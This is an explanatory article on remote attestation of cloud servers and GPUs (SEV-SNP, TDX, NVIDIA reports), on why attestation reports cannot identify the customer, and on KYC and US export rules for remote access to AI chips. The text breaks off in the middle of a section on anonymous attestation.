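# Attesting a machine's state and attesting who is using it

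## What remote attestation proves, and the parties it leaves unnamed

In remote attestation, a device sends a distant party signed evidence about its hardware, firmware and configuration. A bank might demand this evidence before its servers interact with another system, or a company might before letting a laptop onto its network. In cloud computing, attestation usually benefits a customer whose program runs on someone else's machine. Before sending confidential data, the customer can check that the processor is genuine and that the machine started the software the customer chose.

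All of this evidence is about the machine and does not show who is renting it. Some policy proposals, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would require large cloud companies to verify any customer who wants enough computing power to train a frontier AI model, much as banks verify customers under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. A US Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to keep restricted companies, including AI developers in China, from renting time on advanced American chips over the internet, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

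Evidence about a party and evidence about a machine come from different procedures. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) distinguishes credentials, which prove an identity, from attestation, which proves the integrity of whatever that identity runs on. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, explains that two computers opening an encrypted connection can authenticate each other's network names without getting any evidence about each other's hardware and software.

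### How the check runs

Remote attestation relies on hashes, signatures and certificates. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. Changing one byte of the file changes the number, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same number. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key made the signature and that the message has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. One certificate can certify the key that signs the next, forming a chain that the checker follows up to a root key they already trust.

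A measurement is a hash of software or settings that the hardware itself records. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, walk through one design, in which a small security processor on the chip builds up the measurement while the software loads. For each page of memory it computes

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, pᵢ)

where H is the hash function, dᵢ₋₁ is the running value so far, and pᵢ describes the new page (a hash of its contents, its address, its type and its permissions). The last d in the series is the measurement. Loading the same pages in another order gives a different result, and so does altering one byte of a measured page. Whatever the machine reads from disk or downloads after start-up leaves the value as it was.

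In the cloud, the machine being attested is often a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer run by the provider's software, called the hypervisor, which can read everything in the machine's memory. For a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor never holds. Tenants cannot observe this protection remotely, so they ask for an attestation report.

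Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, gave the participants their standard names. The document, RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force, calls the device the attester and its signed claims evidence. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to produce evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. In its most common form the exchange runs like this:

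1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number, the nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. The chip combines the nonce with its measurements and a description of its firmware and settings, and signs the whole with a private key that stays inside the hardware. The result is the attestation report.
3. The verifier follows the certificate for that key up to the chip maker's root key, and checks that the maker has not revoked any certificate on the way.
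4. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the values it expected.
5. The relying party receives the result and decides, by its own policy, whether to send data, grant access or accept a claim.

One organisation can play several of these roles. A tenant that checks its own rented machine is both verifier and relying party. In proposals for governing AI, the relying party may be a regulator, a treaty body or an auditor, as in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper judges that attesting workloads on AI accelerators to the standard that governance requires still needs research and development.

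### What follows from a valid report

Steps 3 and 4 establish different things. The certificates and the signature show that a genuine chip made the report, and Asad and colleagues stress that a valid signature shows no more than that. Everything else depends on comparing the measurements with expected values, which the party deploying the software must calculate in advance from builds that are identical byte for byte. A tenant can do this for its own software, but a regulator who receives the measurement of a private system has nothing to compare it with until the tenant hands over the software or someone trustworthy vouches for the measurement.

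The nonce shows roughly when the chip signed the report. Nobody could have known the number beforehand, so the chip must have signed after the verifier chose it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in the report may be much older than the signature, for example if the machine recorded them at start-up, and that the machine's state may change immediately after the chip signs. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) write in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* that most current practice checks a machine once, typically at start-up, and gives no assurance afterwards. They propose checking the software every 60 seconds by default, for as long as it runs.

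Asad and colleagues end their account of attestation with a list of what it does and does not prove. It proves genuine hardware, a particular firmware version, a particular set of bytes at launch, and whatever extra data the virtual machine asked the chip to include. It does not prove that the code is secure, or that no one has broken into it since launch. The list does not mention the user's identity. The closest entry is an optional signature. The owner of a virtual machine can sign its expected measurement before launch, and the report then shows that the holder of a certain key authorised the launch, but someone still has to establish whose key it is.

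### Seven answers to "who is using it"

Provider P operates a server with eight GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and customer C rents the whole machine. Under the framework of Spina and colleagues, each GPU must produce its own report in addition to the main processor's, and if any GPU fails the check, the whole machine fails. The challenges to the processor and the GPUs all derive from the same inputs, so the verifier can tell that the answers belong to the same round of checking. A successful check therefore covers the whole server but does not identify who is using it.

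There may also be a reseller R, who rents the server from P and rents it out to C. P's records then show R's account and may not include C. C may in turn be running work for an end user U, who deals only with C. The question of who is using the server then has at least seven possible answers.

| Party | Relation to the server | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Built the chips and certified their signing keys | The makers of the processor and GPUs |
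| Machine owner | Holds title to the hardware | P, or a finance company that leases the server to P |
| Provider | Operates the server and rents it out | P |
| Reseller | Rents from the provider and lets to others | R, where there is one |
| Tenant | Holds the account to which the provider assigned the server | C, or R once R stands between P and C |
| End user | Has work running on the server | C itself, or C's customer U |
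| Controlling person | Owns or directs the tenant company | Whoever stands behind C |

Even these categories can be too coarse. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) splits the cloud provider into a hardware provider, which controls the physical servers and the network, and a host manager. Spina and colleagues place an application operator between the infrastructure tenant and the end user.

They also list the question each party wants attestation to answer. The provider asks whether its machines run good firmware. The tenant asks whether the machine it ordered is genuine and started the right system image. The application operator asks whether its programs and models are running unmodified, and the end user asks whether the service is safe to send data to. All four questions are about machines and software, and none of the parties asks who the tenant is.

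The lower rows of the table matter most for a rule on remote access. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data-center company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Perfect attestation of every chip in such a company's data centers would not settle the suspicion, because a forbidden customer could be using chips that are all genuine and correctly configured.

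### Why any occupant fits

Suppose C's lease ends on a Friday, and on Monday P rents the server to D, a company nobody has checked. D starts the same publicly available system image that C used, with the same settings, so the measurement is identical. The certificates are also the same because the chips haven't changed. The verifier sends a new nonce, gets a new signature, and every check passes as it did the week before.

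A plain report has the form Sign(k; n, m, s), where k is the chip's private key, n the nonce, m the measurements and s the firmware versions and settings. The tenant's name is not among the inputs, so no one can recover it from the output. A private system image can still provide a hint. If only C builds software with a certain measurement, that measurement suggests the tenant is C, but it doesn't prove it, because anyone with a copy of the image can start it and get the same value.

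RFC 9334 discusses a smaller version of the problem, in which a company attests the laptops on its network and wants to admit only the ones it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer's endorsement is not necessarily enough to authorise access, which may require specific information such as a public key for the device, a component or the user. That information has to come from somewhere other than the manufacturer, which does not know who will buy or use the laptop.

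Parts of this technology are designed to withhold the names a regulator might want. Attestation reports can reveal a lot about a device and its users, and the RFC mentions an approach called Direct Anonymous Attestation, in which a device proves that it belongs to a large set of genuine devices without including personal information in the evidence. Confidential virtual machines are also meant to protect privacy, by keeping the provider from seeing what the tenant is doing.

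Attestation can still support an identity check that something else performs. The RFC's example is the FIDO login system, in which the user's device verifies a fingerprint or PIN. The website never receives the fingerprint. It relies on the device to recognise the person, and on attestation to show that the device is trustworthy. Connecting a rented server to a customer calls for a similar link, called a binding, which cryptographically ties evidence about a machine to evidence about a party.

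### Four questions for any binding

Bindings differ a great deal in what they are worth, and four questions bring out the differences:

1. Who could have produced this evidence?
2. Which two things does it link?
3. For what moment or period does the link hold?
4. What remains true if someone passes on a key or a challenge?

Even a plain attestation report, with no binding, can leave doubt about who produced or influenced it. By design, only the chip can produce the report, but Asad and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the signing keys on one generation of AMD processors, which is enough to forge reports from the affected chips. Spina and colleagues also distinguish evidence that rests on the chip maker's certificates alone from evidence that passes through a checking service run by the cloud provider or the hardware vendor.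 On the eight-GPU server, the processor's evidence might be of the first kind while the GPUs' evidence depends on a vendor's service. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined the confidential virtual machines on offer in the public cloud and found that all the major providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervene in the attestation process itself. Evidence should count for less when the party under scrutiny could have shaped it.

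The report links a chip's key to a state of hardware and software. Connecting the chip to C takes more links, such as from the chip to a key that C holds, from that key to C's account, and from the account to a company whose documents someone has inspected. Each link must share an object with the next, so proof that a key belongs to C is useless if the report includes a different key.

An attestation report describes the machine at one moment, shortly after the nonce is issued. KYC duties and access rules concern periods, such as March to June, when C had the server. Two reports an hour apart can both pass verification even if the tenant changed in between. Frequent reports on the machine do not help much, because P can reassign a server without changing anything that the chip measures.

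The question about passing on credentials or challenges is usually the hardest. C can give U a password, a private key or a remote login, and every signature made with the key afterwards will still verify. A signature shows that someone used the key, but whether it was C depends on how C kept the key. A challenge is even easier to pass on. In a relay, P receives a nonce meant for the server in C's hands and forwards it to another machine of the same type. The verifier then gets a valid, fresh report that accurately describes the wrong machine.

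## What a hardware report contains and who fills in each field

An attestation report is a fixed list of fields followed by a signature. On AMD's server processors, the report is 1,184 bytes long and the signature covers the first 672. Some field values come from the chip itself. Others come from the provider's hypervisor, software inside the virtual machine, or that software's owner, and the chip copies several of these into the report without interpreting them. Because one signature covers all these fields, it does not show which values the chip checked and which it only copied. Anyone using a report as evidence about a customer has to know who supplied the field they are relying on.

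### AMD's report, field by field

SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. Firmware on the chip's security processor builds and signs the reports, and AMD's published specification for this firmware gives the source of each field.

Several fields describe the hardware. CHIP_ID is a 64-byte identifier unique to the processor. Powell's *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (2022) explains that it connects the report to the certificate for the key that signed it. A platform setting can mask the identifier with zeroes. The report also lists firmware versions. The provider's hypervisor can make one of these fields show an older version than the one installed, but not a newer one. Powell says this helps when the provider updates the firmware before its tenants' systems are ready for the new version.

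REPORT_ID is a random number that the firmware generates for each virtual machine and keeps for as long as that machine exists. In the earlier example, where D takes over C's server and starts the same system image, REPORT_ID would differ, so a verifier that kept C's last report would see that a new virtual machine had started. It could not tell whether D had started it or C had restarted.

To produce the MEASUREMENT field, the hypervisor loads the pages of memory and gives each one a type, and the firmware hashes them. One type is for pages that the firmware encrypts but does not measure. The hash includes such a page's address and type, but uses zeroes in place of its contents.

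POLICY contains rules for the virtual machine, such as whether the provider may use debugging commands on it. The hypervisor supplies the policy at the start of the launch, and the firmware stops the launch if the server does not comply. For example, if the policy forbids simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share a processor core, the launch fails on any server that has this feature switched on.

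Two fields, HOST_DATA and REPORT_DATA, can hold any data, and AMD specifies that the firmware does not interpret it. The hypervisor supplies the 32 bytes of HOST_DATA at the end of the launch. Software inside the virtual machine supplies the 64 bytes of REPORT_DATA each time it requests a report, and normally includes the verifier's nonce there.

Before the launch, the owner of the virtual machine's software can also sign a block containing the expected measurement, the policy and two 16-byte labels, FAMILY_ID and IMAGE_ID. The firmware compares the measurement and policy with what the hypervisor has set up, verifies the signature, and stops the launch if either check fails. Otherwise, it writes a hash of the owner's public key into ID_KEY_DIGEST. If a second key certified the first, the firmware also writes a hash of that second key into AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST. Powell pairs these two fields with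 the question "Is this you?", which the owner can answer by looking at its own keys but a regulator cannot.

### What the chip can check

The firmware can check a value only when it has something to compare it with. It compares the measurement with the owner's signed block, and the policy with the server's configuration. It also checks much of the information the hypervisor gives the virtual machine about the processor's features, and replaces values that would leave the machine insecure. But the chip has no list of customers, so the firmware can't check an account number in HOST_DATA. If P writes C's account number there, the firmware will sign it, as it would sign D's account number or a row of zeroes.

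The signature does establish which side wrote each field. When software inside the virtual machine wants a report, it encrypts the request with a key it shares only with the firmware. The hypervisor delivers the request but cannot read it or change it without detection, so REPORT_DATA must come from inside the virtual machine. The hypervisor supplies HOST_DATA once, at launch. If P puts a customer's account number there, P cannot change it while the virtual machine runs, but P could have entered a false number at the start.

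Relying on the provider to fill in HOST_DATA is awkward. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as an attacker but trusts whoever houses the hardware not to attack the chips physically. In today's clouds, the same company usually fills both roles. A tenant who only wants to keep data private loses little if HOST_DATA is false, because a false value does not let the provider read memory. But in a KYC check, the customer's mark would be the most important value in the report, and it would come from a party that the design assumes may be lying.

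HOST_DATA has one side effect that a tenant could notice. When a virtual machine asks the firmware for a secret key, for instance to encrypt stored files, the firmware always mixes HOST_DATA into that key. If P restarted C's virtual machine on the same server with a different account number in HOST_DATA, C's software would get a different key and could not open the files it had encrypted earlier. C would learn that something had changed, but only if its software had requested such a key. A number that was wrong from the beginning would not cause this problem.

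The provider can also request a report about C's virtual machine without C's help. The firmware then fills REPORT_DATA with zeroes and puts a special value in another field, so a verifier can tell that the host made the request. Such a report cannot contain a nonce, so nobody can tell how old it is, and P cannot use it to answer a fresh challenge on C's behalf. But P could start its own virtual machine, choose both HOST_DATA and REPORT_DATA, and get a valid signature over the pair.

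Even inside the virtual machine, the cloud provider may control some of the software. SEV-SNP divides a virtual machine into four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most powerful. Software can request reports only for its own level or a less privileged one, and the report shows the level. A verifier therefore needs to know whose code runs at the level that filled in REPORT_DATA.

### Intel's counterparts

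TDX, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP, has most of the same fields under other names. Intel's specification (2025) groups them by who sets them and when.

| Content | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the initial software | MEASUREMENT | MRTD | The hardware's trusted software computes it from pages the hypervisor loads |
| Security settings | POLICY | ATTRIBUTES | The hypervisor, at launch |
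| Chip identifier | CHIP_ID | No such field | The chip |
| Free space for the provider | HOST_DATA | MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | The hypervisor, at launch |
| Free space for the virtual machine | REPORT_DATA | REPORTDATA | Software inside, with each request |
| Hashes of software that loads later | No such field | Four RTMR registers | Software inside, while it runs |
| Signer of the software | ID_KEY_DIGEST, AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST | MRSIGNER, on versions that support it | On AMD, the owner before launch; on Intel, software inside while it runs |

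Intel describes MROWNER as an identifier for the virtual machine's owner, but the hypervisor sets it, along with MRCONFIGID and MROWNERCONFIG. All three are software-defined, so the people who write the software decide what the values mean. The Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes MRCONFIGID as 48 bytes of immutable storage. If C's name appeared in MROWNER, the report would show only that the provider's software had put it there.

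The RTMR registers have no equivalent in AMD's report. Software inside the virtual machine updates them as it runs, according to the formula

RTMR[i] = SHA384(RTMR[i] ‖ x)

where SHA384 is a hash function, x is the new value and ‖ joins two values end to end. The software could use a hash of an account identifier as x. It could not take that entry out again later, because every new value of the register depends on all the earlier ones. As with the other free fields, the hardware does not examine what x refers to.

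A TDX report needs an extra step before anyone outside the machine can check it. The processor protects the report with a code that depends on a secret key inside that processor, so only the same machine can verify it. Software in the virtual machine then asks for the report to be converted into a "quote". A small protected program, the quoting enclave, verifies the code and signs the contents with its own key, whose certificates lead back to Intel. Newer platforms can use a special virtual machine instead of the enclave. The report has no field for a chip identifier, so only the certificates can link it to a particular processor. The process starts inside the virtual machine, whereas AMD's firmware also accepts requests from the host.

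### The GPU's report

Most of an AI server's computing power is in its GPUs, which produce their own reports. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on NVIDIA's H100. Much of the system is proprietary, so they read the open-source drivers, intercepted messages between the software and the GPU, and compared the results with patents and talks. They could not determine which of two small processors inside the GPU performs attestation, because an NVIDIA talk contradicts NVIDIA's patents. Both processors are inside the protected area, so security does not depend on which one it is.

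NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's silicon during manufacturing. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. The device identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key signs the reports.

The request comes from a verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine. It first collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver, the software that operates the GPU. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates are no longer valid. It requests the report only after these steps. The report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions. The verifier compares the records with reference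 files it downloads from NVIDIA.

A relying party usually sees the outcome of this work as a list of claims. Version 3.0 of the list, in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, has six claims about the result as a whole and 31 about each GPU. Of those 31, 21 give the results of checks, such as whether the certificates are valid and whether the measurements match the reference values. The other ten are:

- the GPU's hardware model
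- a device identifier, called the ueid
- an identifier for the firmware's manufacturer
- the driver version
- the version of the GPU's start-up firmware
- whether secure boot, which admits only approved firmware, is on
- whether debugging is on
- the nonce
- the issuer of the claims
- optionally, the GPU's connections to the switches that link it to other GPUs

None of the claims names a customer or identifies the virtual machine that is using the GPU. The only organisations named are the issuer and the firmware's manufacturer. One of the six overall claims is called "sub", for subject, but that is the standard term for whatever a set of claims describes, which here is GPUs.

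The nonce is the only value the requester chooses. One of the checks shows that the nonce in the report matches the one sent to the GPU, but not how the requester chose it. A random number, a hash of C's account identifier, or the number 7 padded with leading zeroes would all pass.

The device identifier contains no information about time. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result in which two GPUs have different identifiers but share one nonce, and the certificates for their reports expire on 31 December 9999. The identifier could help an investigator recognise the same GPU in the records of several providers or customers. It stays the same when the tenant changes, so someone would still have to keep those records.

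Whoever controls a GPU's driver can request a report from the GPU. Intel notes that the evidence comes from the driver, which must run on the same server as the GPU. When P assigns a GPU to C's confidential virtual machine, the driver runs inside that machine, so C's software requests the report and supplies the nonce. But Gu and colleagues assume that a hostile host can detach GPUs and reassign them from one virtual machine to another. P could take a GPU back, attach it to its own virtual machine, and request a valid report with any nonce. That report would have the same kind of signature and the same device identifier as the one C requested.

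### Combining the reports, and whom to trust

The processor and the GPUs report separately because they usually come from different manufacturers, and each signs with a key that leads back to its manufacturer's root. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential mode cannot work on its own, because all the sensitive code and data start out in the confidential virtual machine, which also has full power to configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine therefore defeats the GPU's protection as well, so a GPU report is not enough without the processor's. The processor's report, in turn, does not cover the GPU's firmware.

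Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, combines processor and GPU verification. A program on the tenant's side collects evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU driver and sends both to Intel. The service verifies the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service. NVIDIA returns a signed result, and Intel checks its certificate and includes NVIDIA's result in a larger signed result of its own. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, enough for the server that C rents from P. When Gu and colleagues ran their tests, their eight-GPU server did not support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they had to use one at a time.

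This arrangement requires both companies' services to be available. If NVIDIA's service fails, Intel issues no result, and the verifier's nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel also offers a version that verifies the GPU's evidence locally, but it still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, published the draft framework by Spina and colleagues, which gives names to the different kinds of trust involved:

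- **Type A** evidence has a certificate chain that ends at the chip maker's public root, with no service in between. The relying party trusts only the manufacturer's certificates.
- **Type B** evidence passes through a credential or a verification service of the cloud provider. The relying party also trusts the provider to do part of the checking.
- **Type C** evidence comes through a service that the chip maker runs. The relying party trusts the maker both to build the chip and to operate the service honestly.

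One server can mix these types. In the combined result from Intel Trust Authority, however, both parts are type C, because Intel and NVIDIA each verify evidence about their own chips. Anyone who relies on that result trusts two manufacturers and two online services.

The framework requires implementers to disclose the type of each piece of evidence. It does not rank the types, because relying parties have reasons to trust different companies. A tenant that already trusts P might accept type B without much worry, but a regulator checking whether P rents to forbidden customers would have good reason to refuse it, since P would be helping to verify evidence about itself.

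Type A would not settle the regulator's question either, because the types concern how a relying party learns that the hardware and its report are genuine. If P wrote C's account number into HOST_DATA, that number is still P's own statement, even when the certificates chain directly to AMD. A verification service that copies the number into its result adds a second signature, but neither the service nor the chip has independent information about P's customers.

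### Where a mark of the customer could go

A mark could be an account number, a hash of one, or a key that belongs to the customer. The existing formats have room for it in these places:

| Place | Who writes it | What the hardware or its trusted software checks |
|---|---|---|
| HOST_DATA (AMD) | The provider's hypervisor, at launch | Nothing about the value |
| MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG (Intel) | The provider's hypervisor, at launch | Nothing about what the value means |
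| REPORT_DATA (AMD), REPORTDATA (Intel) | Software inside the virtual machine, with each request | Nothing about the value |
| FAMILY_ID, IMAGE_ID (AMD) | The software's owner, in a signed block | The signature on the block, but not what the labels mean |
| ID_KEY_DIGEST, AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST (AMD) | The firmware, from public keys that come with the signed block | That the matching private keys made the signatures, but not who holds them |
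| MRSIGNER (Intel, where available) | Software inside the virtual machine, from a signed structure | The signature, but not who holds the key |
| MEASUREMENT (AMD), MRTD (Intel) | Whoever builds a system image with the mark in it | Nothing about the mark; it only enters the hash |
| RTMR registers (Intel) | Software inside the virtual machine, while it runs | Nothing about the mark; it only enters the hash |
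| GPU nonce (NVIDIA) | Whoever requests the report | Nothing about the value; the GPU returns it under its signature |

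## How an account or a key is connected to a verified customer

Someone has to verify company C and record the result before anyone can take a mark in a report to mean C. Banks have long done this under their own know-your-customer (KYC) rules, mostly with identity papers, company registers and phone calls. The cryptography can only build on the recorded result.

### From a company to a number

Suppose C asks provider P for an account with access to large GPU servers. A careful check runs roughly like this:

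1. C gives P its registered name, company number and address, and names the people who will run the account.
2. P looks C up in the official register and checks the applicant's identity documents. P also needs evidence that the applicant may act for C, since anyone can copy a company's details from a public register.
3. P traces C's ownership. If a holding company owns C, P asks who owns the holding company, and continues until it reaches individuals or a company with no parent.
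4. P compares all these names with government lists of restricted parties and decides whether to accept C.
5. P opens an account and records that it belongs to C, or certifies a public key that C controls.
6. P repeats parts of the check later, because owners, directors and lists change.

If the mark is a key, step 5 needs an extra test. C could submit somebody else's public key, by mistake or on purpose, so P sends a random challenge and asks C to sign it with the private key. P can then issue a certificate that names C and contains the public key. (For a key made inside a rented machine, the certificate also has to draw on an attestation report.)

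An account number is only an entry in P's database, and P can change that entry without leaving a trace outside its own systems. If P signs a certificate, anyone who keeps a copy can later prove what P signed.

If C fails a later check, P can close the account or revoke the certificate. P usually revokes a certificate by adding it to a published list that verifiers check. Anyone reading old records needs to know why and when this happened. If a thief copied C's key in April, every signature since April is in doubt. If C was sold to a restricted company in June, its signatures from April are still good evidence that C was the customer then. An investigator cannot tell these cases apart if the list shows only "revoked."

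### Errors that every later signature inherits

The simplest failure is that P accepts a forged registration certificate and issues a real account to a company that does not exist. From then on, the chip's reports and the customer's signatures will verify, and the account number will match in every record. Signed electronic documents from the registry would make forgery harder, but some registries record what a company's founders declare without investigating it.

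A nominee company's documents can all be true. The company is lawfully registered and has a real office and a local director, but the director takes instructions from a business that P would have refused. Their private agreement appears in no register, so P traces ownership only as far as the director.

C can also pass the check honestly and then hand the account over to another company. Stronger logins help against thieves, who don't have C's security token or an employee's fingerprint, but do little if a C employee willingly logs in every morning on the other company's behalf.

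Control of C can change without a handover. If someone buys C's shares, the company, its staff, its account and its key all stay the same. Unless C reports the sale, P finds out at the next check. If P checks once a year, its record of C's ownership can be wrong for almost a year while every signature remains valid.

Finally, P's staff may link an account to the wrong company, by accident or deliberately. An outside body could do the checking instead, which would help a regulator who distrusts P, but that body can make the same mistakes.

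Ordinary evidence is the remedy for all of these problems. A payment from an unrelated company might expose a nominee, and so might a visit that finds the office is only a mailbox. If a firm with ten employees and no known product rents 800 GPUs, that warrants a phone call.

### What providers already knew in 2024

Providers already hold some of this evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reported that providers were collecting data for billing, marketing, service analysis and legal compliance. Each had at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers used its hardware. Heim, Fist and colleagues judged this probably enough to measure how much computing power a job used, and to develop ways of distinguishing broad types of work, such as training a model and running a finished one.

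Without access to a customer's code and data, providers could not verify finer details, such as what kind of data the customer trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would eventually let customers prove such details without revealing the rest of their code and data.

These limits concern what the customer is doing. It can also be hard to tell who the customer is, because a billing record shows only who pays, which may be a parent company, an agent or a reseller, and usage data doesn't identify who was using the account.

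Heim and colleagues proposed that providers should verify customers' identities, keep records and cut off customers who break the rules. They compared this to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases. They also wanted the scheme to cover AI companies that run their own data centers, so that none could avoid it by calling its use internal. In that case the provider and the customer are the same company, so the provider's check gives an outsider little assurance.

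### The law in December 2026

The United States has approached the problem through a proposed requirement that cloud companies identify their customers and through export controls on chips.

The Department of Commerce published the proposed rule on 29 January 2024. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records and report to the government. Each American provider would need a written Customer Identification Program, which the National Law Review compared to the know-your-customer (KYC) information that banks keep. Providers and foreign resellers would also have to report any foreign person they knew to be training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity.

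The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* has a separate section on foreign resellers. If P were American and R and C were both foreign, R would have to identify C even though P never dealt with C.

Commerce had not finalised the proposal when the AGORA archive of AI laws collected its copy in March 2025, and does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on AI training.

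Export controls originally did not cover remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers them, concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that data centers could therefore give remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips there would have required a licence.

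The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that gives restricted companies "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargo that includes China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

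"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An NVIDIA H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight GPUs each. C's single server would be far below it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the count can extend across several data centers if their operator has networked them to work as one. This makes the ownership check more important. Ten shell companies that each rent 80 GPUs would each be below the threshold, and P can add up their GPUs only if it knows that the companies share a restricted parent.

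The rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. BIS's summary does not prescribe a technical method, so a company can meet this duty without any attestation. The general export regulations treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

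If a data center abroad starts providing significant computing power to restricted companies after its chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a licence. Data centers that were already doing so before the rule was published have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from its effective date, to obtain one if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

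Another export rule makes KYC a condition of selling chips to China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The Federal Register text requires the company that finally receives the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The bureau would thus depend on a chip buyer in China to check the identity of its own users.

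Ownership tests differ between rules. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, so P would have to calculate ownership percentages as well as find the parent's headquarters. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends the rule through 10 January 2027.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would go further and bring remote access under the export control statute itself. The U.S. House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page. In June 2026 two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report to Commerce suspected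 misuse by foreign adversaries, as IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### The case for leaving the name out

There are strong reasons not to build this connection into hardware. A chip can keep the same identity for its whole life, so if its reports carry a mark of the customer, anyone who collects enough of them and can decode the mark can tell which company used which machine, and when. C could plausibly say that a spreadsheet leaked from P was wrong or forged, but would find it much harder to dispute a series of reports signed by the chip and by C's own key.

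Competitors and governments could misuse such a history. A competitor could learn when C began a large training run. Heim and colleagues observed that many prominent AI companies either operate large clouds or partner with companies that do, so C's rivals may end up holding the records. A government could learn which newspaper had suddenly rented a server to search a leaked archive.

Verification can also expand to cover more people. The 2024 proposal concerned foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to limit oversight to the few customers working at the frontier of AI, but they also suggested adding domestic customers above a threshold. Laptops and phones can produce attestations too, and a government used to seeing verified names from data centers might ask for the names of people using those devices.

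People have objected to identifiable chips before. In 1999 Intel gave its Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups protested, and Intel left the feature out of later processors.

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, acknowledges the concern that robust enforcement of AI rules could enable mass surveillance, and counts the erosion of personal privacy among the worst ways AI governance could fail. But the essay suggests that we may not have to choose between privacy and verification. Protected hardware could force every use of a model through access controls, safety filters and audit logging without anyone collecting personal data or reading users' chats.

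That would work for rules about what people may do with a model, since the same filter can apply to everyone. It does not help with a rule that depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, because the provider still has to learn at least one fact about the customer.

### Attestation without identifying the chip

Direct Anonymous Attestation hides which device is answering. The chip generates a secret number f, and an issuer signs f without seeing it. The signature is the chip's proof of membership in a group of genuine devices, but the chip never shows it to a verifier. In response to a challenge, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the chip has a valid signature from the issuer on some secret number, and that it used the same number to compute

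N = ζ^f mod p

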